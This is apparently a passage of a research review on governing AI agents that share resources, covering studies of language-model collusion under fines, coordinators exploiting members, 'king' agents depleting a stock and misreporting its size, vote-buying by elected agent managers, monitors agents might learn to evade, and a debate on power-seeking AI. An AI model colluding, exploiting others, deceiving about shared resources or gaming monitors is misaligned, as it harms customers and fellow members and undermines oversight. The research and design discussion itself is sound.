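The monitoring program used fixed thresholds and no language model. It checked for signs such as one firm dominating a product, or both firms changing their output in the same direction at once. A second program could apply only the penalties in a public rulebook, and it logged each one. An offender first got a warning, then a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it was excluded from the market for several rounds. Firms could reduce their fines by competing properly for two rounds in a row.

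The researchers tested three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against copies of themselves and against each other. They ran each arrangement 90 times and graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Warnings and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
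| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more when the ban was in place. Penalties reduced the average grade for every model and every pairing.

The threat of a fine was not enough by itself, though. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, or nearly five fines per run, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or other penalty. It suspended firms only 12 times, and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not shown signs of coordination for long enough. The first fine, set at 35% of profit, may have been too low in some cases. Even if detection were certain, it would not deter a firm that could raise its profit by more than about 54% through collusion.

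The improvement may be smaller than it appears, for two reasons. The collusion grade was based on market concentration and specialisation, which the monitor also used to trigger penalties, so the firms may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. Total profit was 16% lower than with no rules, but some of that drop came from the fines. The firms also received a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

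The experiment also made the rest of enforcement easy. There were only two firms, and the operator knew which was which, could see everything they produced, and deducted the fines from their profits. Companies that share a resource would first have to set up ways to identify participants, monitor their output and collect fines. The results are good evidence that sanctions can change models' behaviour when a written rule doesn't, but weaker evidence that a federation could impose them.

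### Breaches that benefit the owner

An owner usually has a reason to find and fix an agent that breaks rules by mistake. But collusion, as Reid and colleagues point out, typically benefits the organisation that deployed the agent, while customers bear the cost. The owner may not have asked for it, but may still prefer not to investigate why profits have risen.

This can happen without the sellers exchanging any messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations there adopted pricing software. That software was not based on language models.

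Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared agreement require every member to monitor its own agents and share the data. They also recommend that the marketplace look for patterns across sellers, such as matching price rises. Such a pattern is a reason to investigate but not proof of collusion, since sellers whose costs rise together will also raise prices together. The monitor in the Cournot experiment avoided punishing ordinary competition at the risk of missing some early collusion.

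A federation of sellers is a poor judge of breaches that keep prices high, because every member may gain and the customers who lose are outside the federation. By contrast, if three hospitals overuse a shared stock, at least one of them will usually suffer and complain. Whoever monitors the sellers should therefore answer to customers or a competition authority as well as to the members.

### Ostrom's principles for a lasting commons

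Self-policing has a better record in groups whose members suffer from each other's breaches. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities, in countries including Spain, Switzerland and Japan, that managed shared resources without privatising them or handing them to a central authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles distinguishing the arrangements that lasted.

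| Ostrom's principle | How the hospitals might apply it |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The treaty lists the product, the members and their agents. |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The limits rise and fall with the supplier's output. |
| A say for those whom the rules affect | The hospitals decide together on any change. |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | The hospitals appoint an auditor and can replace it. |
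| Graduated sanctions | A small first breach brings a warning, and later ones cost more. |
| Fast, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | An arbitrator decides within two days. |
| Freedom from outside interference | The health ministry lets the hospitals run the treaty. |
| Local arrangements within larger ones | Several regional treaties share a national reserve. |

Computer scientists applied these principles to software agents long before language models. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) expresses six of the eight in a formal logic that tracks how events change what each agent may do. It assumes that decisions come too fast for human operators, that there is no central controller, and that agents sometimes take more than their allocation, by mistake or on purpose.

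In simulations by Pitt and colleagues, Ostrom's principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. They conclude that the principles are both necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution of this kind. That is a strong claim to base on agents whose possible behaviour the researchers had programmed, since language models can find options that nobody listed. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) warn that autonomous agents may work around rules and penalties to reach their goals. They also argue that no system yet counts as a true society of AI agents. So nobody can yet observe whether Ostrom's principles hold for one.

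Graduated sanctions make sense for agents because a first breach is often a software error, and a harsh penalty would drive away members who meant no harm. But these sanctions depend heavily on recognising repeat offenders. If a first offence brings only a warning, an agent that returns under a new name after each offence will never pay a fine. Penalties should also reflect how serious a breach is, so an agent that empties the warehouse on its first day should get more than a warning. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) stresses the seriousness of the breach in its version of the principles.

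### How federations fail

Members of a federation share authority, which creates ways to cheat that Ostrom's resource-sharing communities did not have. The political scientist Jenna Bednar argues in *The Federal Problem* (2008) that any federation has a built-in incentive to deviate from the agreed division of authority. Good design can reduce these breaches but not eliminate them.

*Federalisms* (Bednar, 1997) distinguishes power grabs between the centre and the members from attempts by members to shift burdens onto each other. Members may also shirk by relying on others' sacrifices. One of the hospitals, for example, might keep no emergency stock because it expects to borrow from the other two. A limit on orders would not catch this, because the hospital could stay within its 300 boxes every week and still leave its partners to pay for the reserve.

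The natural sanction in a federation is retaliation by the other members. But in *The Safeguards of Federalism*, Bednar notes that retaliation also hurts those who carry it out, so it does little to prevent minor breaches. Two hospitals would be unlikely to suspend a treaty over five extra boxes. Federations of agents may do better than states here, because software can charge for the extra boxes automatically at almost no cost. Large breaches would still need human judgement.

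The centre may encroach on the members' powers because it can do a job more efficiently, or because some members have captured it and want to shift burdens onto the rest. Bednar's *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment* adds a less obvious reason. Someone who has to reach a target may prefer a risky task to one they do well. In her example, an agent averages 7 on its own task and 4 on another agent's, but needs 8 to earn a reward. Its results on its own task hardly vary, while its results on the other task range evenly from −1 to 9. It has no chance of reaching 8 on its own task and a 10% chance on the other, so it interferes, even though it does worse on average. It may also get credit for what the more competent agent achieves.

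A coordinator could face the same temptation if its operator rewards it only for meeting a target. Measuring its average performance and recording who made each decision would reduce the temptation. Members might also threaten to leave, if they can do so without losing too much.

No single safeguard catches all of this. In *Coverage*, Bednar discusses structural, political, judicial and popular safeguards, and argues that federations do best when these make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Redundancy*, she points out that members exploit the system if safeguards react too rarely, and become frustrated with it if safeguards punish too often. For the hospitals, this suggests combining an automatic limit on orders with an arbitrator for disputes and a way for ward staff to complain.

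### Limits built into the infrastructure

The supplier's system could refuse to sell a hospital more than 300 boxes instead of punishing it for ordering too many. Ghoroghi distinguishes *regimentation*, which makes a violation impossible, from *enforcement*, which detects and punishes it. Regimentation doesn't depend on the chance of being caught or on whether the offender can pay. But it works only where every use must pass through a point that somebody controls, and it can't easily allow for an emergency the designers didn't foresee.

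Quotas, prices and automatic pauses are the main options, and they depend on identity to different degrees.

*Quotas* keep each member's use within a known amount. The system must still identify which agents belong to which member, or a hospital with two accounts will get two quotas. Ghoroghi also warns that if a system checks requests one by one against a shared margin, agents will race to use it up. The system needs a rule for dividing the margin as well as a check that nobody exceeds it.

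*Prices* depend much less on identity. In the commons game, a charge of slightly more than 0.7 per unit would make overuse unprofitable. This is much lower than the penalty of 2 because everyone who takes a unit pays, not just the 35% who get caught. Fifty purchases under different names cost as much as one large purchase, so an owner gains nothing by splitting its orders. However, a price that deters a small clinic may not deter a large hospital, and a price that is too low may let the stock run out.

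*Automatic pauses*, or circuit breakers, respond to total use. Reid and colleagues propose slowing requests when the total passes one threshold and stopping the whole system at a higher one. Nobody has to identify who is responsible, but a pause also hurts members who obeyed the rules. An agent that expects a pause may rush to take more beforehand.

Reid and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret so that agents can't game them. In the Cournot experiment the rulebook was public, which makes it easier for firms to comply and for outsiders to check the enforcer. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules and penalties but keep some alarm thresholds confidential. The arbitrator would still need to see those thresholds so that members could contest decisions properly.

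Rules can also change outcomes without restricting how much anyone takes. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested four language models, each running four buyers and four sellers who traded under five sets of market rules. The buyers' values and sellers' costs stayed the same throughout. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when they submitted sealed bids and a central program matched them, but only 56.4% when the program paired them at random and each pair bargained.

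The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but 14.3% when buyers posted them. Whoever designs a marketplace can therefore favour one side without breaking any rule, which is another reason to give members a say in the design. The best rules differed by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains under central matching but only 35.2% in a continuous auction, so an operator should test the rules again when members switch models.

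### When the limits don't work

A built-in limit protects nobody if someone sets it up wrongly. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills and tells it that everything it can reach is a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected the test to the internet. The agent could then break into another company's real systems while following its instructions exactly.

The company can't count on the agent to stop and ask if it finds evidence that its surroundings are real. A cautious agent would, but this one may explain the evidence away and carry on with its task.

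A quota can fail just as easily. An update to the supplier's software might change the hospitals' limit from 300 boxes to 3,000. Every agent could then overorder without having to evade anything. If the members have stopped keeping their own records because the quota seemed to make that unnecessary, they may not notice until the warehouse is empty.

Limits therefore need regular tests and a separate way to detect breaches. The supplier could send its own system a test order for 301 boxes every night and raise an alarm if the system accepts it. The hospitals could compare their total orders with the treaty each week, using records that don't come from the software that applies the quota. Each check is inexpensive and would catch the error in the example.

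### Who pays for enforcement?

Enforcement creates a commons problem, since every member benefits from an auditor, whoever pays. Suppose an auditor costs £3,000 a month and saves each of the three hospitals £2,000. No hospital would hire the auditor alone, but if they split the fee equally, each is £1,000 better off. The treaty should therefore make paying a share of the fee a condition of membership.

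Equal shares are less fair when members differ in size. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table of Ostrom's principles, relates the amount each user may take to what that user must contribute in labour, materials or money. A hospital allowed twice as many boxes as another could pay twice as much towards the audit.

Funding the auditor from fines would avoid a fee, but it would give the auditor a reason to report breaches that didn't happen. A fixed fee removes that incentive but leaves the auditor with little reason to look hard. The members could occasionally plant a breach to see whether the auditor finds it.

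Pitt and colleagues found that the right amount of monitoring depends on how the members behave, because monitoring uses up resources that the members could otherwise share. Frequent checks make sense in a group with many cheats, but they may use more resources than they save when most members comply.

The open internet has no membership fee to collect. It also has no established issuer of agent identities, a role Reid and colleagues compare to that of Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for secure connections and became nearly universal. They think a standards body with government funding may be best placed to fill this role, but none has taken it on. Stopping a failure that spreads across platforms raises a legal problem as well as a financial one, because it is unclear what protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's agents to contain the damage.

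## Can a federation stop its coordinators from exploiting members?

Several hospitals could let one hospital's agent buy dressings for all of them, so that they negotiate with the supplier only once. This coordinator could cheat the other hospitals by keeping the best discounts for its own. Bednar explained why a centre may take over work that its members do better. A coordinator can also exploit members while doing only the job they gave it, and their simplest defence is to leave the federation.

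### How large a group can exit protect?

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, work out when the threat of leaving is enough to keep a selfish coordinator honest. In their model, agents that share a coordinator also share its running costs, so each pays less as the group grows. But the coordinator also loses less when any one of them leaves. The model uses these symbols:

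- *m* is the number of agents in a group, including the coordinator.
- κ is the fixed cost of running a group for one round. The group splits it equally, and an agent on its own pays all of it.
- ℓ is what a member loses each round by giving up control of its decisions.
- *d* is what the coordinator gains each round by exploiting one member, who loses the same amount.
- *L* is the number of rounds before members next have a chance to leave.
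- δ is the chance that the interaction continues after each round.
- α is the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves when it can.

An agent on its own pays κ, while a member that the coordinator treats fairly pays κ/*m* + ℓ. Joining is therefore worthwhile if

*m* ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ).

The coordinator compares a gain now with a loss later. Exploiting one member yields *d* in each of the next *L* rounds, as long as the interaction continues, so the expected gain is *d*(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ). If the member then leaves for good, the coordinator's share of the fixed cost rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), a difference of κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) in every later round. The expected loss is αδᴸ/(1 − δ) times that difference. It is at least as large as the gain if

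*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / (*d*(1 − δᴸ)).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99, *L* = 5 and α = 1. The first condition then requires at least 2.5 agents, so the smallest group worth joining has three. The right-hand side of the second condition is about 48.5, so a group of seven meets it (7 × 6 = 42) but a group of eight does not (8 × 7 = 56).

| Group size | Cost per round to a fairly treated member | Coordinator's gain from exploiting one member | Coordinator's loss if that member leaves for good |
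|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

In groups of three to seven, 30 agents need five to ten coordinators. The agents would pay a total of 30 per round if they all stayed independent, 18.4 in one large group, and 20 in five groups of six. The smaller groups would therefore still keep 86% of the large group's saving.

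Agents won't necessarily keep their groups within these limits. An eighth agent still saves a little by joining a group of seven, even though this makes everyone in the group easier to exploit.

The upper limit also depends on the assumption that a coordinator values its members only because they share its costs. A commercial coordinator that charged each member a fee would lose that fee whenever a member left, however large the group was. With these numbers, a fee of slightly more than 0.02 per round would deter exploitation, provided that nobody replaced the departing member.

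### What 30 agents did

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations to see how language models behave in this setting. Each simulation had 30 agents, all based on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Between periods, agents could leave, join another group or volunteer to become a coordinator. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to maximise its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment". An exploited member always noticed and had to leave at the end of the period.

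In five of the runs, one coordinator began with all the other agents as members. In the other five, every agent began on its own.

| Result | One coordinator at the start | Independent at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of that size | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of members' time under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
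| Coordinators' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several groups of a suitable size existed side by side in 117 of the 200 periods, but a group counted even if its coordinator was exploiting members. Groups also kept changing. They grew to as many as 14 agents, their coordinators exploited some members, the victims left, and new groups formed.

The coordinators took nearly all the benefit. A share above 100% means that the members as a whole would have done better on their own. Some of the difference between the two kinds of run may come from the first period, when a single coordinator could exploit up to 29 members at once. But exploitation stayed higher in those runs afterwards, so the effects of starting with one coordinator may be hard to undo.

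### Why certain exit didn't deter exploitation

In the formula, a member who leaves is never replaced, but in the simulations another agent could take the empty place before the next period began, and the coordinator then lost nothing from the departure. Exploited members who left could also return, because they had a 50% chance of regaining the option to rejoin before each later choice of group. Some coordinators expected this when they decided to exploit.

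When a member leaves a group of seven, the coordinator's extra cost is only 1/42 per round. By the formula, the place would have to stay empty for about 200 rounds before this cost outweighed the gain from exploiting one member. That is 40 periods, twice as long as the simulations lasted. In a group of three, 14 rounds would be enough. Exit is therefore a reasonable defence in very small groups, but near the upper limit on group size it works only if recruits are extremely scarce.

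Newcomers also had no warning, because agents could see how large each group was but not how its coordinator had treated other members. If they had known, they might have stayed away, and the empty places would have taken longer to fill.

How a coordinator judges these prospects depends partly on the model behind it. The researchers gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the same 1,988 situations in which Luna coordinators had decided whom to exploit. Sol began exploiting at least one additional member in 41.8% of them, and Luna in 31.8%. Both models volunteered to be coordinators more than 96% of the time, so their willingness to take the role did not indicate how they would behave in it.

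In the situations where only Sol exploited members, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher fees it would pay after members left, while Sol's were mostly about how soon others would replace them. A model's written explanation may not reveal what caused its decision, but given how the simulation worked, Sol's reasoning was arguably better. A more capable coordinator may be better at noticing when it can exploit members without losing anything.

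Luna exploited less often in groups of three to seven (20.8% of the time) than in larger ones (28.0%), as the theory predicts, but the difference is modest. The comparison with Sol also covers only single decisions in a world that Luna's choices had created, and 30 Sol agents might have formed quite different groups.

### Bosses and kings

Members of a real federation may be unable to leave, for example because the coordinator controls the only supply of a resource they need. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what happens when one agent has more power than the others over a shared resource and nobody can leave.

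Four copies of a model share a stock worth $120. Each can take up to $30 per round, in steps of $3. What remains then doubles, up to $120, but the stock collapses if less than $12 is left. Every dollar an agent takes earns it 33 cents, and every dollar left in the stock earns each of the four agents 25 cents.

In the first version, all four agents are equal and choose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the other three took, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the final version, only the king can see the size of the stock, and the others have to rely on what it tells them.

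The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds for six of the models.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who reports the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who reported the stock.

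The kings also acted against their own interests. If the other three agents leave $60, a king that takes it all earns $20 and ends the game, while a king that takes nothing earns $15 and the stock returns to $120 for the next round. When Borah asked six models directly whether immediate or sustainable extraction paid more over several rounds, they answered correctly at least 92% of the time, but most of them still depleted the stock when they played.

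This failure differs from the one in the delegation simulations, where exploitation could benefit the exploiter. A threat to leave works only on a coordinator that considers its future losses, and most of these kings did not.

Human kings were more restrained than several of the models. Borah based the games on an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. The human kings played only once, so they had no future stock to protect. The models played 12 rounds, and in the first, GPT-4o kings took $17.40 while GPT-4o-mini kings took $72.60.

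The workers also contributed to the damage. In the boss game, workers on four of the six models took more than a sustainable share much more often than the same models did among equals. They may have been trying to take something before the boss could, though the experiment doesn't establish why. Either way, a coordinator's power can lead members to overuse a shared resource before the coordinator has used that power.

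Kings who controlled information misstated the stock in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models usually reported less than there was, which encouraged the other agents to take less. Borah also tested two models with neutral names, calling the king "Agent D", and neither behaved noticeably differently, so the results don't seem to depend on the associations of the word "king".

Most of these models are at least a generation old, and the agents couldn't talk, punish the king or form alliances. The experiment is best read as a test of power without safeguards. It is a reason to let members see a shared stock for themselves, even when they trust a coordinator to manage it.

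### Voting a coordinator out

Members who can't leave a federation might still be able to vote on who coordinates it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents an elected manager. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the group divided it equally. The manager could see what each agent had contributed and could fine or reward individuals. Every five rounds, the incumbent defended its record, candidates made speeches and private offers, and the group voted.

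Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, each time switching between Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Voters split their votes among several challengers, so the incumbent won with the largest share.

Seyedin and colleagues infer that elections do not correct bad leadership without a diverse electorate, but the evidence is thin. Single-model groups replaced no managers in 27 elections, which would happen about 10% of the time even if they had the same 8.3% chance of replacing a manager in each election as mixed groups. The mixed groups also contributed to the pot in 99% to 100% of decisions, so they may have had little reason to want a new manager.

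It isn't clear how much the managers themselves achieved. Grok contributed in 16% of decisions with no manager and no communication, and in all of them under a manager. But the groups with managers could also communicate, and communication alone raised Grok's rate to 95%.

Paying the manager led more agents to privately offer favours for votes. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen Plus did so. When the job paid 5 tokens a round, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok did too, and Qwen Plus's rate more than doubled. GPT-4o made no such offers in either case. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward.

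A manager with a budget for rewards has an advantage in this kind of election. A federation could reduce it by giving that budget to somebody who isn't a candidate. It could also hold a runoff between the two leading candidates, so that challengers don't split the vote against the manager. Neither change has been tested yet. With only five runs per condition, small differences between the models may be due to chance.

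### Email and Mastodon

Email users have been able to choose among many providers for decades. Anyone can run a mail server, and servers with different owners exchange messages under common standards. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, calls this federation and argues that it makes decentralisation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) reports that 44.6% of the popular internet domains that could receive email ran their own mail servers in 2016, but only 22.4% did by July 2026. Google received mail for 21.8% of the domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next provider Berezin could name had 1.9%. The list of popular domains changed in 2022, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

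Email hosting is less concentrated among less popular domains. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30 million zones and finds that about three-quarters of the market is spread across hundreds of regional companies and self-run servers. Many of these domains belong to small businesses whose email came with their website. Counting domains gives a tiny shop the same weight as a large employer, so Google and Microsoft probably hold a larger share of mailboxes than of domains.

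The dominant providers are sometimes local companies rather than the same global firms. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025) studied the domains of five European countries. The five largest email hosts served 29.1% of Slovakia's domains and 70.1% of Estonia's, and their combined share was rising in all five countries, but the largest host in each country was a local company.

Nottingham attributes much of email's concentration to the fight against spam. Running a server has become harder as the defences have grown more complicated, so people hand the job to specialists. Large providers also have more power over small ones than the reverse. If a large provider treats a small server's messages as spam, the server can no longer reach many people, and its operator has little recourse.

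In the delegation model, this amounts to a rise in κ, the fixed cost that each independent agent bears alone. With the other values unchanged, joining a group never benefits an agent when κ is 0.5, but it does in groups of three or more when κ is 1. The same change could happen among agents if fraud made it expensive for each owner to check strangers' agents, because owners would then hand the checking to a few coordinators.

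Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, became concentrated for a simpler reason. When people fled other social media in late 2022, its developers began sending new users straight to their own server, mastodon.social. Mastodon (2026) explains that this spared newcomers a confusing choice and gave them a stable place to start. By September 2026 the server had 263,283 monthly active users (mastodon.help, *Single Instance view*, 2026), probably about a third of the network.

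The pattern predates that decision, though. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) found that a tenth of Mastodon's servers held almost half its users, and that failures at ten servers could remove 62.69% of all posts. Many servers also rented space from the same few hosting companies. Still, *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) concluded that the wider network to which Mastodon belongs was less concentrated than social media in general, so federation may slow concentration even where it doesn't prevent it.

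A dominant member can also stop federating. Nottingham gives the example of XMPP, a chat standard that lets users of different services talk to each other. Many of the largest services that adopted it kept their users inside a single system because nothing required them to connect to others. A coordinator of AI agents could do the same once its group includes most of the agents its members want to reach.

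This suggests that people tend to move to the largest groups for convenience and reliability, without asking whether their leaving would matter to the group. It doesn't prove that large email providers exploit their customers.

### Many coordinators, one model

If a federation's five coordinators all run on one model, they may not decide independently. Suppose each coordinator exploits its members in 30% of situations. If the coordinators decide independently, all five exploit their members at once in only 0.2% of situations, so an unhappy member can almost always find a better group. If they always decide alike, there is no better group to join in 30% of situations. If they decide alike in half of all situations and independently in the rest, there is no better group in about 15%.

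Nobody knows where real coordinators would fall in this range. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues raise the problem but didn't measure whether Luna coordinators made the same choices as each other. Two copies of a model can act differently if their groups have different sizes and histories. But a flaw in how the model reasons about departures would affect every copy, and an update from the supplier could change every coordinator at once.

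Using different models would help only if they make different mistakes. Luna and Sol agreed on whether to exploit in 65.7% of the matched situations. Given their overall rates of exploitation, they would agree about 53% of the time by chance, so their decisions were correlated, perhaps because both tended to exploit when it was most profitable. Diversity can also raise the average rate of exploitation, as it would if Sol replaced some Luna coordinators, because Sol exploits more than Luna.

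Separate coordinators can depend on the same infrastructure even if their models differ. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, examined servers that give agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 76 that responded, 65 were on Cloudflare's network. The sample exaggerates the concentration, because 56 of the 76 came from a single commercial platform, Smithery. Among the 20 from the protocol's official registry, at least nine were on Cloudflare. A Cloudflare failure could cut off tools for agents whose owners believed they had chosen independent suppliers.

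The platform also affects what outsiders can check. On Smithery, 53 of the 56 servers required a login before listing their tools, compared with 10 of the 20 servers not on Smithery. Requiring a login keeps intruders out but also prevents prospective customers from scanning a server for malicious instructions before signing up.

A federation that wants independent coordinators should ask each one to disclose its model, hosting company and owner. It could then give them all the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together, which would be a better test of their independence than counting the coordinators.

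### Do the proposed remedies work?

Civic AI argues that communities should be able to replace any agent that serves them, and makes "exit readiness" its main public measure of this. The delegation model offers a rough way to judge Civic AI's untested safeguards, such as portable data and end dates. Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest as in the simulations. The last row extends the formula of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues to a case they did not calculate.

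| Arrangement | Largest group in which exit deters exploitation |
|---|---|
| As in the simulations | 7 |
| An exploited member leaves only 25% of the time | 4 |
| Members can leave every round | 16 |
| Members can leave only every 20 rounds | 3 |
| The coordinator gains half as much from exploitation | 10 |
| All members leave if the coordinator exploits anyone | 48 |

Portability, which lets members take their records with them, makes mistreated members more likely to leave. If they now leave only a quarter of the time because they would lose their records, full portability could raise the limit from four to seven. But the simulated agents already had nothing to lose by moving except their place in the group, and their coordinators still took more than 90% of the gains. Portability also makes it easier for a bad coordinator to recruit replacements. It would work better alongside a public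 record of why members left, so that newcomers know what they are joining. The record should probably be short, since long ones seemed to confuse the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

Members have far more power over a coordinator if they leave together than if they leave one by one. A coordinator that loses every member has to bear the whole fixed cost itself, which in the model deters it from exploiting anyone in groups of up to 48. But members who are doing well would have to give up a good arrangement for the sake of one who isn't. A treaty could commit them to leaving in advance, but it would work only if they had reliable evidence of the exploitation and the coordinator couldn't replace them with new recruits.

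**Exit drills** test whether a member can leave without losing its service. They are useful because a right to leave may fail the first time someone tries to use it. But Civic AI's two drills a year don't shorten the wait before a member can leave, and the table shows how much that wait matters. A hospital could get more protection by sending a tenth of its orders through a second coordinator all year. It would always have a working alternative and could compare the two coordinators' prices. Nottingham similarly recommends asking how easily users can switch providers or use several at once.

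**End dates** remove a coordinator that voters would probably have kept in office out of habit. But a coordinator about to retire has no future membership to lose. In the two most successful king experiments, GPT-4o and o3 took little from the stock in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. A federation could hold back part of the coordinator's pay until an auditor has checked its final weeks of work. The end date also has to apply to whoever operates the coordinator, or the same company could start a new agent with the same model and members. Civic AI proposes term limits for the people who run its agents, which would partly address this problem.

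Changing coordinators too often can also reduce how much members contribute. In the elections study, groups contributed most under a permanent manager and least when the role rotated every round, although a term of several months would be much less disruptive.

**Caps** can limit a group's size or the coordinator's power, and the evidence is better for limiting power. Keeping groups to seven agents would prevent the most lopsided cases, but Luna coordinators began exploiting members in about a fifth of decisions even in groups of three to seven. The boss and the king in Borah's games differed only in how much they could take. Limiting the powerful agent to the same $30 as everyone else preserved the stock much more often. GPT-5 succeeded in all five runs with that limit and in none without it.

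A cap of this kind doesn't depend on members noticing that something is wrong, finding another group or persuading others to leave. For the hospitals, the cap could let the coordinator place orders but not change how the dressings or discounts are divided. The supplier would send each hospital its own delivery and invoice. The coordinator could still negotiate badly, but it would have much less opportunity to keep what belongs to the others.

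## Can restrained agents survive competition with unrestrained ones?

Limiting a coordinator's powers protects members only from agents bound by those limits. Another company could run an agent with no spending cap, no end date and no duty to its neighbours. If that agent grew faster than restrained agents, a federation would last only until someone declined to join it.

### The argument on LessWrong

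In September 2025 a commenter called plex, who has worked in AI safety for about a decade, put this objection to Tang. The commenter called limited agents a reasonable place to start, but expected a world full of them to be unstable for five reasons:

1. Capable systems drift towards pursuing long-range goals unless somebody can guarantee that they and all their successors stay limited.
2. Agents that seek power tend to end up with more of it.
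3. As AI systems improve themselves, people lose the ability to steer them and become easy to manipulate.
4. Several powerful AIs may do best by merging their aims, and people would have little to offer in that bargain.
5. A powerful agent gets round a rule by choosing the nearest option that the rule doesn't forbid.

Goal-seeking of this kind, plex wrote, is "a weed which grows in the cracks of any strong cognitive system".

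Tang replied that caps on an agent's scope, budget and speed keep it from pursuing a goal without limit as it becomes more capable. People could have one agent simulate how proteins fold and another share results between laboratories, instead of asking one system to cure cancer. Each could get much better at its own job without a mandate to take over the other's.

This is a fairly good answer for agents with caps, as long as the caps hold, but it doesn't cover agents without them. Another reader pointed out that limited aims are not obviously a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If everyone else holds back, a group that drops its limits could gain a huge advantage. Tang accepted this for environments where attack is easier than defence, but argued that cooperation between limited agents can be stable where defence is easier, so people should work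 to shift the balance toward defence.

A third reader found the drift towards goal-seeking plausible but questioned its speed. An agent improves partly by learning from its errors. Updating a very large network after each error may take so much energy that a group of smaller, specialised learners does better. If so, people might have time to notice the drift and correct it, but nobody in the thread could estimate how much time.

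The first two steps of plex's argument can also be disputed. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a desire to dominate is typical of organisms that evolved by natural selection, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. But an owner may find an agent most useful when it takes supplies or customers from others, so selection for usefulness doesn't rule out aggression towards outsiders.

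### Where Tang and plex agreed

The two then talked for an hour and published the conversation as *Symbiogenesis vs. Convergent Consequentialism*. In biological symbiogenesis, one organism absorbs another and both live on as parts of a larger one, like the mitochondria in our cells. Tang hoped that people and AI systems could combine in a similar way. In plex's view, competition would favour the combinations that gave their human part the least say.

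Tang and plex discussed Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superhuman Minds look after people. If each Mind competed only for itself, plex argued, those that devoted fewer resources to people would gradually win. If a rule required every Mind to house 100,000 people, Minds would end up doing so in whatever way used the fewest resources. People in the novels are protected because the other Minds would unite against one that did something repulsive.

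Tang agreed that a community that spends resources on tending its gardens would lose to an "ironclad" it had no way to punish. Both wanted a system at the top that stops the worst behaviour and leaves the rest alone. This is a significant concession, because such a system goes beyond the loose confederation Tang had described in the comments.

They still disagreed about whether such a system could last. Tang compared unlimited AI to Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol set a deadline for phasing out Freon when alternatives were not yet viable at scale, which forced companies to develop them. plex thought people could give up Freon because doing so cost them little, whereas unlimited AI systems would earn far more than limited ones. plex added that restraint is a matter of degree, and that finding out how far someone has departed from it takes far more resources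 than hiding the departure.

### Shutting out a lone taker

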